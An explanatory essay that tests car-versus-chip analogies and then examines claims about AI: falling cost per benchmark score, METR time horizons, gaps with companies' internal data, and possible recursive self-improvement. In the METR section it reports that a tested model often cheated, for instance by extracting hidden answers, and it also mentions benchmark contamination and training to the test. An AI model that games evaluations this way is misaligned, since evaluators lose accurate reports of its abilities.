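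The claim is wrong by a factor of two on those numbers. Transistors per chip rose 760,000-fold. The Daytona's top speed was about 280 kilometres per hour, so the imaginary car would reach 213 million kilometres per hour, a fifth of the speed of light.

*The Economist* was right, however, because it used a different figure. Wladawsky-Berger (2016), summarising the same article, reports that the newer chip delivered about 400,000 times the computing power of the 4004. Multiplying the Daytona's speed by 400,000 gives 112 million kilometres per hour, or 10.4% of the speed of light. The error arises only when someone repeats the conclusion with the wrong measure.

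### What a car cannot copy

Sam Fuller, then chief technology officer of the chip maker Analog Devices, explains in Scientific American's *Moore's Law* that cars and aircraft have to deal with the speed of sound and with the size and mass of their passengers, whereas a bit has no fundamental size or weight. The British Rolls-Royce that fits on a full stop would be too small to carry anyone.

Under Dennard scaling, smaller transistors were both faster and less power-hungry. In a car, speed and fuel economy conflict. Air resistance grows with the square of speed, and power is force times speed, so

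drag power ∝ speed³

energy used against drag per mile ∝ speed²

The power needed to overcome air drag rises with the cube of speed, so a Beetle 3,500 times as fast would need 3,500³, or about 43 billion, times as much. If drag takes 30 kilowatts at a normal Beetle's top speed, the fast one would need 1.3 million gigawatts, more than 60 times the world's rate of energy use. The formula is only a rough guide at 300,000 miles per hour, and the air would destroy the car. Overcoming drag would also take 12 million times as much energy per mile. To go 90,000 times as far on a gallon at that speed, the car would have to get about a trillion times as much useful work from each gallon.

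A car could not travel two million miles on a gallon of petrol, even at walking pace. A gallon contains about 120 million joules, and 2 million miles is 3.2 billion metres, so the car could use only 0.04 joules per metre. Even with a perfect engine, the total resistance on the car could be no larger than the weight of four grams. Ordinary petrol cars turn roughly a fifth of their fuel's energy into motion, so a perfect engine would take Krzanich's Beetle from 22 to about 110 miles per gallon. Any further gain would require reducing resistance by making the car lighter, smaller, smoother or slower.

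The cost of materials also limits how cheap a car can be. A Beetle weighs about 800 kilograms, and a few cents would not pay for one kilogram of its steel. The price of a transistor could fall without cheaper silicon because engineers put more transistors on the same area.

Even if such a car were possible, few people would pay much for its speed. A 20-mile journey at 60 miles per hour takes 20 minutes. Doubling the speed saves ten minutes, doubling it again saves five more, and no car could save more than 20. Traffic would also limit the benefit. Krzanich joked that his audience would still have been stuck on Highway 101, driving at 300,000 miles per hour in every gap. By contrast, putting more transistors on a chip reliably gave computer buyers something they wanted for many years, even though they didn't want transistors for their own sake.

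Fuel economy matters more to drivers than top speed, though less than the joke implies. Caltech's magazine Engineering & Science estimated the full cost of driving in 1980, including insurance, licence fees and depreciation. A mile cost 24.9 cents in a car that did 15 miles per gallon and 23.4 cents in one that did 20. The difference implies a fuel price of 90 cents a gallon, so fuel accounted for 4.5 of the 23.4 cents. At 2 million miles per gallon, fuel would be almost free, but a mile would still cost about 19 cents. Depreciation was the largest cost. A $6,000 car lost $2,400 in its first year, enough to buy fuel for 32,000 miles even at $1.50 a gallon.

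### How cars did improve

Bill Dally, then chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia, told CNET that he owned a car from 1964 and another from 2010. He saw little difference in top speed or fuel economy, though the newer car was safer and more comfortable. Other pairs of cars differ more in performance. A 2012 Ford Focus has roughly twice the engine power of a 1970 Ford Maverick, a comparable compact car, and goes at least one and a half times as far on a gallon. It also costs more, even after adjusting for inflation.

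Dally mentioned safety only in passing, but it is one of the areas where cars improved most. The table covers the United States and gives every change as an improvement rate, so halving deaths per mile counts as doubling miles per death.

| Measure | Period | Change | Improvement rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road deaths per 100 million miles | 1971–2015 | 4.46 to 1.15 | 3.1% |
| Risk of death, counting only changes to vehicles | late 1950s–2012 | down 56% | about 1.5% |
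| Common exhaust pollutants from new cars | 1970 to the late 2010s | down about 99% | about 10% |
| Problems in five-year-old cars | 2005 to about 2010 | down about a third | about 8% |
| Fuel economy of new cars and light trucks | 1975–2023 | 13.1 to 27.1 miles per gallon | 1.5% |

The first two rows come from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Deaths per mile fell by nearly three-quarters, but safer cars account for only part of the drop. Seat-belt laws, campaigns against drunk driving, better roads and better emergency medicine also contributed. The agency's estimate for vehicles alone covers equipment such as seat belts, airbags and electronic stability control.

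The pollution figure comes from the Environmental Protection Agency, which says new cars are roughly 99% cleaner than 1970 models for hydrocarbons, carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and particles. That is a hundredfold improvement in less than 50 years, about as fast as the rise in watts per dollar from solar modules between 1968 and 2009. The rate is approximate, because a 98% reduction would be only a fiftyfold improvement. The figure also excludes carbon dioxide, which depends on how much fuel a car burns.

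People who use a Rolls-Royce to compare cars with chips don't mention cleaner exhaust, partly because buyers did not choose this improvement. Federal law required manufacturers to limit pollution. As with pollution controls on coal plants, most of the benefit went to people breathing the air.

The reliability figure comes from a Consumer Reports survey, which found about a third fewer problems in five-year-old cars than in cars of the same age in April 2005. Owners of about two-thirds of the newer group reported no problems. A rate based on two surveys a few years apart is weak evidence of the longer trend.

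Fuel economy improved the least, and not steadily. The Environmental Protection Agency's average for new vehicles fell from 22.0 miles per gallon in 1987 to 19.3 in 2004. Engines kept improving during those years, but manufacturers used the gains to sell heavier and more powerful vehicles. Miles per gallon therefore understates what engineers achieved, though it is the right measure of fuel use per mile.

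Cars still improved much more slowly than chips on every measure in the table. The record contradicts only the stronger claim that cars hardly improved at all.

### Crashing twice a day

The car industry's reply in the 1997 joke is a good criticism of the comparison, because price and fuel economy don't measure reliability. A Rolls-Royce at $2.50 sounds wonderful because people assume it would work as well as a normal one, but computers of the 1990s often failed. Their owners tolerated this because restarting a PC took a few minutes. A car that fails on the motorway can kill people, so a quality-adjusted price would have to give reliability far more weight for a car than for a computer.

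The joke has a mismatch too, because boasts about computers are mostly based on the cost and speed of chips, while the faults it lists come mainly from software. The imaginary car shuts down during a left turn and won't restart until the driver reinstalls the engine, and its airbag asks "Are you sure?" before it inflates. Transistors were very reliable by then, but the PC as a whole was not.

### Boasts, reproaches and warnings

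Many of the people who made these comparisons had something to sell. *Computerworld* was advertising itself, Gates was addressing a computer trade show, and Krzanich was celebrating his own company's products. Intel's 2011 promotion also shows how freely a promoter can choose what to measure. It used the price of a transistor for cars, instructions per second for typing speed, and the number of transistors for a village of 100 people that grows into the world's largest city. These measures changed by factors ranging from 54,000 to 1 million.

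The comparison can also sound like criticism of car makers. In Siemens' *Moore’s Law, the auto industry and the need for a new innovation*, Andrew Macleod complained in 2016 that journalists always portrayed the car industry as backward. He countered that Google's self-driving cars had covered more than a million miles over seven years before their software was at fault in an accident, and asked how many articles newspapers would publish without a correction if they were as accurate. Like other such comparisons, his is weak because there is no reason to equate one mile with one article.

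Dally warned his own industry that if Moore's law fizzled, "we'll start to look like the auto industry." This came true on one measure. In Coyle and Hampton's data, the cost of computing on main processors fell by an average of only 3% a year between 2015 and 2022, about as fast as American roads became safer. But AI chips, including Nvidia's, kept improving far faster.

A defender of the comparison could say that nobody takes it as a forecast for cars. People find exponential growth hard to imagine, and a four-cent Beetle gives them a sense of what a factor of 60,000 means. This defence fairly answers most of the physical objections, because Krzanich was not proposing to build the car.

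The defence works less well for compounding, because one final number hides how the growth happened. Showing the price over time would be more informative. At Krzanich's rate, the price of a $2,400 Beetle falls 22% a year, the size of a good sale discount, so the car costs about $197 after ten years, $16 after 20, $1.33 after 30 and 4 cents after 44. The whole series shows readers that an ordinary-looking percentage, repeated for long enough, produces an absurd result, whereas "four cents" alone may lead them to conclude that chips made some enormous leap.

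The factor by which chips improved is also not evidence that car makers lacked effort or talent. To make that case, a critic would have to show that car makers missed improvements that were physically possible and that buyers or the public would have valued.

### How to check a comparison

The same steps work for cars, aircraft or any other pair of technologies.

1. **Find the first dated version.** A famous name is not a source. Gates's real speech has a different price from the popular quotation and no mention of fuel.
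2. **Write down the two products and the two years.** "Computers" could mean a transistor, a processor or a whole PC, and the starting year may be missing.
3. **Work out the implied factor.** For a price, divide the real starting price by the imaginary one. For speed or fuel economy, divide the imaginary figure by the real one. Then compare the result with the technology's record. Intel's 2011 promotion fails here. It claims that Apollo 11, at $355 million, would cost about as much as a latte if space travel had followed the price of transistors. A $4 latte implies a factor of 89 million, but Intel's own factor is 54,000, which gives a mission for about $6,600.
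4. **Convert the factor to a yearly rate.** Over T years, the improvement rate is factor^(1/T) − 1. A factor of 60,000 is 28% a year over 44 years and 73% a year over 20.
5. **Check that both prices are for the same kind of thing.** The price of one transistor corresponds to the price of some small unit of transport, such as carrying one person for one mile. It does not correspond to the price of a whole car.
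6. **Try another measure of the same progress.** If the imaginary car's speed goes from 300,000 to 86 million miles per hour, as the Beetle's does, the exact number means very little.
7. **Ask whether the improvements could happen together.** A faster car uses more fuel per mile, so speed and fuel economy cannot both rise as they do in the joke. A physical limit may also rule out one of them alone.
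8. **Look up what the slower technology did improve.** For cars, that includes deaths per mile and exhaust pollution as well as price and speed.
9. **Turn the comparison round.** If the number of transistors on the 4004 had grown as slowly as the fuel economy of American cars, 1.5% a year, a processor in 2015 would have had about 4,400 of them. At the 10% a year of cleaner exhausts, it would have had about 150,000, slightly more than Intel's 286 processor had in 1982.

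## Comparing AI with earlier technologies

In September 2026, Roodman and Bye revived the car comparison to describe AI. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), they asked readers to imagine the price of a new car falling from $50,000 to $296 in two years. Their article summarises a longer report for Epoch AI, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), which Luke Emberson co-wrote. The report tracks the lowest cost at which any available model reaches a fixed benchmark score.

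### The cheapest way to reach a score

AI companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. The price per token is easy to look up but a poor measure of what an answer costs, because some models use far more tokens than others, especially reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer. Suppose an older model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 2,000 of them on a question, while a newer one costs $2 per million and uses 20,000. The newer model costs a fifth as much per token, but its answer costs 4 cents instead of 2.

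Roodman and Emberson calculated the cost per question. For each benchmark score, they found the cheapest model that could reach it at each date. Like Nordhaus's price of light, this measure tracks the price of a service even when the product providing it changes, so the series continues when a buyer switches to another company's model.

*Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, an article on the Portuguese technology site Pplware, lists the five benchmarks. GPQA Diamond has PhD-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. OTIS Mock AIME and the first three levels of FrontierMath test mathematics. The other two are chess puzzles and "mystery game" puzzles. Data for all five begin in 2023.

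On GPQA Diamond, a score of 75% in the report means a model answered 81.25% of the questions correctly. Random guessing would get a quarter of them right, so Roodman and Emberson count 25% as zero and rescale the rest.

| Average | Fall in cost per quarter | Fall in cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| All five benchmarks | 47% | 13-fold |
| Game puzzles | 39–43% | 7- to 10-fold |
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16- to 19-fold |
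| A score that a model has just reached for the first time | 66% | 75-fold |
| The same score two years later | 32% | 4.7-fold |

The quarterly and yearly figures agree. After a 47% fall, 53% of the cost remains, and 0.53⁴ is 0.079, or about one-thirteenth.

The last two rows matter for anyone extending the trend. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a new level can charge a premium until its rivals catch up, though Epoch AI did not test this explanation. They describe the later fall as half as fast, which is true of the quarterly percentages, but it is only about a third as fast by the logarithmic measure they use to compare AI with other technologies.

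The 13-fold average therefore depends partly on how many newly reached scores it includes. If models stopped reaching new scores, the average would gradually fall towards 4.7-fold a year, or lower, as the existing scores aged.

Costs also fell unevenly. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), costs on FrontierMath changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in the middle of 2026. Buyers who needed that kind of mathematics would have saved little until then.

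### A $50,000 car for $296

The arithmetic of the car is right. A 13-fold fall each year makes 169-fold in two years, and $50,000 divided by 169 is $296.

Roodman and Bye give a second, more extreme car comparison, in which the car costs $69 after a year and a half. It is based on the price of reaching one score on one benchmark. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for about $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall. That is more than 80-fold a year, about six times the 13-fold average. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, used the same example to illustrate the average, which makes the average fall look much faster than it is.

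The equivalent car would be less impressive for a score that models reached two years ago. If its price fell 4.7-fold a year, a $50,000 car would cost about $2,260 after two years.

A taxi fare would also be a closer comparison than a car's sticker price, because people who use an AI model pay for each question instead of buying the model. A $50 ride would cost 30 cents after two years if the passenger always switched to the cheapest taxi that could make the journey. Many AI users don't switch, because changing models takes work and a different model may fail in unfamiliar ways. Epoch AI notes that these users save less than its figures suggest.

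### What "times faster" means

Roodman and Bye write that the price of AI is falling four times faster than that of DNA sequencing, six times faster than computing, 18 times faster than lithium batteries and 54 times faster than electricity. These are ratios of logarithms:

times as fast = ln(13) / ln(yearly factor for the other technology)

The four ratios imply that costs fell each year by a factor of about 1.9 for DNA sequencing, 1.5 for computing, 1.15 for batteries and 1.05 for electricity. Pplware confirms that the report compares logarithms, and it lists the report's yearly factors, which are close to these. The table compares the same factors in three ways. Small differences from the published ratios come from rounding.

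| Technology and period | Yearly factor | Ratio of logarithms | Ratio of percentage falls in cost | Ratio of percentage gains per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing, 2001–2025 | 1.84 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 14 |
| Computing, 1940–2001 | 1.51 | 6.2 | 2.7 | 24 |
| Lithium-ion batteries, 1991–2024 | 1.16 | 17 | 6.7 | 75 |
| US household electricity, 1892–1973 | 1.05 | 53 | 19 | 240 |

A writer could therefore use the same data to call AI twice, four times or 14 times as fast as DNA sequencing. The ratio of logarithms is the best choice because it is the number of years the other technology needs to match one year of AI progress. At their average rates, DNA sequencing takes about four years to become 13 times cheaper, and batteries take about 18 years. The other two ratios change if the calculation uses months or decades instead of years.

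The claim that AI's pace of improvement is unmatched lost its qualifications as it spread. Roodman and Bye wrote in their text that the pace "seems" to be unmatched, and joked that nobody has good data on the price of the wheel just after its invention. Their headline omits "seems", and Tabarrok repeated it as a claim about all transformative technologies in history, although Epoch AI compared AI with only four technologies.

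### A few years against decades

The main AI data cover about three years, and coarser evidence extends the trend back to November 2021, when OpenAI fully released GPT-3. The records for the four older technologies span 24 to 81 years and include both slow and fast periods. A fairer test would compare AI with the few years when each older technology improved fastest.

DNA sequencing does much better on that test. The switch to massively parallel machines cut its cost nearly a thousandfold in four years, or about 5.5-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, AI's 13-fold a year is only 1.5 times as fast, and the 4.7-fold a year for AI scores that are two years old is slower than DNA sequencing's rate. Choosing the best four years with hindsight makes DNA sequencing look faster, but the AI technology has existed commercially for only five years, so it has had little time to show slow periods.

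TechSpot points out that the computing series stops in 2001 and the electricity series in 1973, but these end dates weaken the comparison less than they seem to. They probably make the older technologies' prices appear to fall faster, because computing costs on main processors fell much more slowly after 2005 and American coal plants became more expensive to build after 1970. Performance per dollar for today's AI chips has risen by about 49% a year. If Epoch AI had used only those chips to measure the price of computing, it would still have found AI's price falling about six times as fast.

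AI companies buy computing, so trends in the prices of AI and computing overlap, as do those in the prices of light and electricity. If chips improve 1.49-fold a year and the price of AI falls 13-fold, cheaper computing would account for roughly a sixth of that fall (ln(1.49)/ln(13) ≈ 16%). The rest came from better models and software, changing margins, and buyers' freedom to switch.

The price series also differ in whether one product can replace another. The lithium battery series covers only lithium batteries and excludes anything that might replace them. Epoch AI's AI series tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score, whichever model achieves it. The report acknowledges that the price of thought combines varied and changing services, while the other series probably follow more uniform products.

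AI's total gain is also still far smaller than computing's. AI became about 2,200 times cheaper by improving 13-fold a year for three years, while computing became about 80 billion times cheaper by improving 1.51-fold a year for 61 years. To match that, AI would have to keep up its pace for nearly ten years in total.

### Losses, margins and finished work

In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, reader Nils Lehr objected that AI companies are losing large amounts of investors' money, so falling prices might partly reflect growing subsidies to users. He expected the curve to be much flatter after correcting for these subsidies.

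The correction is probably smaller than he thinks, because only a change in the subsidy affects the rate. Suppose companies charged the full cost in 2023 and half of it three years later. If the price fell 2,200-fold, the cost would have fallen 1,100-fold, or about 10-fold a year instead of 13-fold. If they ended up charging a tenth of the cost, the rate would still be about 6-fold.

Shrinking margins could have a similar effect. If a company first charged five times its costs and competition then forced its price down to cost, a 2,200-fold fall in price over three years would reflect only a 440-fold fall in cost, or 7.6-fold a year. Either correction would matter when comparing AI with batteries, but neither would make AI's progress slow.

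Epoch AI also warns of benchmaxxing, or training models specifically for a test. If small, cheap models learn to reach a fixed score through this narrow practice, the cost of reaching it falls over time. Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy* describes a worse problem with SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce either the original human-written fixes or exact details of the problems, and 59.4% of the test problems it examined had serious flaws.

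Another commenter, Mira, argued that the price of a benchmark answer leaves out most of the cost of finished work, which includes retries, supporting software, checks on the output and a person to approve it. These costs may fall slowly, and they limit how low the total can go, as fuel does for coal power. Suppose a finished task costs $9 in AI use and $1 in human checking. If AI use gets 13 times cheaper each year, the task costs $1.69 after one year and $1.05 after two, and then hardly changes. If the task instead cost $1 in AI use and $9 in checking, two years of the same progress would cut the total by only 10%.

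*Cost-of-Pass* (2025), by Erol and colleagues, offers a measure that includes failed attempts:

cost of a correct answer = cost of one attempt / chance that it is correct

A model that costs 3 cents per attempt and succeeds 75% of the time costs 4 cents per correct answer, while one that costs 1 cent per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time costs 5 cents. Erol and colleagues used this measure to test methods that spend more on each question, such as asking a model several times and taking the most common answer. They found that the small gains in accuracy rarely justified the extra cost. The measure leaves out the cost of checking whether an answer is correct, which is low for mathematics tests but can be most of the total cost elsewhere.

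### Cheaper answers from more expensive models

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, first posted in November 2025 and revised the following March, measured the same kind of price independently. They combined benchmark results from Epoch AI with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025, multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest price that any provider charged for them. For each benchmark they then fitted

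log(cost) = a + b · ln(p / (1 − p)) + c · t

where p is the share of answers that were correct and t is time. The middle term allows for the fact that better scores cost more, so c gives the yearly change in cost at a fixed score.

The price of a given level of AI performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year among models that no earlier model beat on both price and score. Including all the other models almost halved this rate. The programming result is the least certain because it is based on 21 prices for 19 models, compared with 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond.

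These rates are below Epoch AI's 13-fold, though the studies cover different months and benchmarks. Earlier estimates were much further apart. Epoch AI found that the price per token at a fixed level of performance fell 9- to 900-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues note that Erol and colleagues found 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems and 3.23-fold on another. At 5- to 10-fold a year, AI would still be getting cheaper about 2.6 to 3.8 times as fast as DNA sequencing did on average, measured on a logarithmic scale.

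Rates of price decline for different levels of performance vary more than the average rates do. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of achieving the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of achieving the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. The slower rate is below the long-run average for DNA sequencing and barely above the average for computing. Someone using AI for an easy, long-established task may therefore see prices fall no faster than they did for earlier technologies.

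To separate technical progress from competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies sell access to the same open model, so none can charge much more than the cost of running it. After removing the fall in hardware prices from the open-model trend, they attributed about a 3-fold fall in price each year to algorithms, which include better training data and more efficient model designs. If chips contribute another 1.5-fold, the combined fall is 4.5-fold. That leaves a factor of 1.1 to 2.2 for narrower margins and everything else.

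Meanwhile, the cost of running the best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Newer models are often larger and write out longer reasoning, so each question uses more computing. With a fixed budget per question, scores on GPQA Diamond would have improved about half as fast.

Tabarrok's summary, "Smarter and cheaper", is therefore true only for a buyer whose needs stay fixed. In the car analogy, a car as good as the $50,000 model of two years ago now costs a few hundred dollars, but the price of the best car has risen from $50,000 to at least $450,000. An AI user who always wants the best model is in the position of someone who always buys the best car. Epoch AI argues that such high running costs may not last, since each level of performance soon becomes cheaper. But buyers keep moving to higher levels, so their total spending can keep rising.

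### A Moore's law for AI

Other comparisons between AI and chips are about what models can do. The best-known chart comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It shows each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Understanding AI reports that the time horizon was about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and about 4 minutes for GPT-4.

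To find a model's horizon, METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, records how often the model succeeds at each, and fits a logistic curve. In its simplest form the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (L / H)^b)

where L is the length of the task, H is the horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When L equals H, the chance is 50%. If b is 1, the model reaches an 80% success rate only on tasks a quarter as long as H, so a quoted horizon means little without its success rate.

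METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. This doubling rate amounts to a tenfold increase each year, and the doublings come six to seven times as often as under the two-year version of Moore's law.

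The Indian Express article *How do you measure an AI boom?* likens METR's chart to Moore's law and describes AI companies competing for the best score. Companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres, partly in the hope that the trend will continue. Like chip makers' investment, this spending may help keep the trend going. But the competition also gives companies a reason to train models for the kinds of tasks METR uses.

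Counting the components on a chip requires little judgement, whereas a time horizon depends heavily on how evaluators score the tasks. Notes from the Circus gives an example from June 2026, when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden answers. Counting the attempts that involved cheating as failures gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR considered none of the three figures robust. The highest is 24 times the lowest, and at METR's latest rate of progress, an increase that large would take more than 16 months.

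The tasks also differ from most real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that a computer can mark all of them, none involve working with other agents, and few penalise mistakes. METR acknowledges these limits. Witkin also criticises METR's use of times from a small and unrepresentative group of people, which affects the scale of the whole chart.

Very long time horizons are hard even to define. METR (2026) noted in January that people usually collaborate on projects that take months, whereas its tasks are self-contained. A three-year horizon might mean that a model could replace a person who talks regularly to a manager, or one who works alone. The tasks don't include conversations with people, so they can't show which of these it means.

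Unlike the number of transistors on a chip, a time horizon could in principle become infinite, if a model could do anything a person can do however long it took. METR finds this a good argument that the trend will eventually be faster than exponential. Forecasts then become extremely sensitive to small differences in assumptions. If every doubling takes 3.6 months, the horizon grows about a thousandfold in three years. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the doubling times add up to 3.6/0.1, or 36 months, and the horizon becomes infinite in the same three years. If each takes 5% less time, that happens after six years. A few years of noisy data are not enough to distinguish these cases.

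The shape of the curve also depends on the measure. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI (2026) finds that the best score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, when reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The same models show exponential growth in time horizon. Both results can hold because the index has no natural zero, so a percentage rise in it would mean nothing. Describing AI progress as "exponential" therefore depends on the choice of scale in a way that describing the cost of a solar panel does not.

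### Shorter horizons inside the companies

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such forecasts with OpenAI's and Google's data on tasks that AI models do inside the companies. He estimated each model's METR horizon at an 80% success rate from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. These estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as in Google's.

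For the best models on 1 September 2026, he estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours. This is 133 times OpenAI's central figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. A model that can usually finish a day's work on a test might therefore be reliable for only a few minutes on the work its makers give it.

The size of this gap is uncertain. Naam's longer horizons were converted from another index, not measured directly by METR. Some real tasks are also impossible, or too vague for anyone to complete, which lowers the measured success rate without revealing much about the model. If 15% of tasks of every length are impossible, a model must succeed at 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% of all tasks. On the curve above with b equal to 1, this cuts the 80% horizon by three quarters. That could explain part of a 33-fold gap, but not most of it unless the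 curve is much flatter or more tasks are impossible.

A constant gap would also matter less than it appears to. If horizons on real work were 33 times shorter but doubled just as often, they would trail METR's by about 18 months. More importantly, Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts predicted. If this continues, the gap will widen and test results will become steadily worse guides to useful work.

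Four months of data from one company is weak evidence for a lasting difference in growth. Employees may also give better models harder assignments, which would hold down the success rate even as the models improved. Still, Naam's data come from actual use, which makes them a better check on claims about automation than another benchmark. They are mainly evidence against extending METR's curve to all kinds of work. METR's narrower result, that models are improving very quickly at well-specified software tasks, could still be correct.

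### What might keep the curve going

Some of the causes of chips' decades of improvement also apply to AI. Customers pay for better models, and their money helps fund the next ones. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic, a leading AI company, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is an annual rate of close to $40 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's is growing threefold.

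These totals include the cost of serving customers, so they overstate the growth in research. Even so, research effort is rising far faster than it did in the chip industry, where the research needed to maintain progress grew 18-fold in 43 years. Spending cannot grow this quickly for long. If Anthropic's spending kept growing 4-fold a year, it would reach $640 billion after two years and more than $2.5 trillion after three. If AI progress depends on such growth, it will slow when spending growth slows, unless another source of progress makes up the difference.

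Like solar cells, AI models allow quick experiments. Researchers can try an idea on a small model before using it on a large one, and a company can give an improved model to all its customers at once. Large models take longer to train, but the gaps between successive models are short compared with those between successive power stations. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026.

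AI chips gained much of their recent performance by using shorter numbers, which can't get much shorter. After going from 16 bits to 4, only two more halvings are left before each number is a single bit. Better algorithms have no such obvious limit, though nobody knows how long they can keep cutting costs to a third each year.

AI may differ most from earlier technologies in how much it can help improve itself. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, but they still had to decide what to try and interpret the results. AI models can now do some of this work too. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez explains how the effect could build on itself. If a model does a large share of the coding and experiments, the next model arrives sooner and does even more of the work, which speeds up development of the one after it. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement,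 or RSI.

METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November 2026. It estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the change. Its best guess was that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. If so, progress without that help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

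The change surprised many specialists. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted the parts that METR found most useful. The 80% figure is particularly uncertain. Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave these informal polls very little weight. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the company's index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

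A doubled rate of progress also does not show that each improvement speeds up the next. If AI makes research twice as fast and its contribution then stays the same, progress follows a steeper but still straight line on a logarithmic chart. Progress keeps accelerating only if each improvement in the models speeds up research more than using up the easier ideas slows it down.

Chip density doubled about 19 times while research productivity fell 18-fold, so each doubling made research about 14% less productive. If AI followed the same pattern, each doubling of capability would have to add about 17% to the total research effort to keep progress steady. Progress would speed up if AI added more than that, and slow down if it added less, unless companies also added people or computing power. No one has measured well how much each doubling lowers research productivity in AI or how much it adds to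 research effort, and a "doubling of capability" means different things on different scales.

METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in that conclusion, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the 11 weeks.
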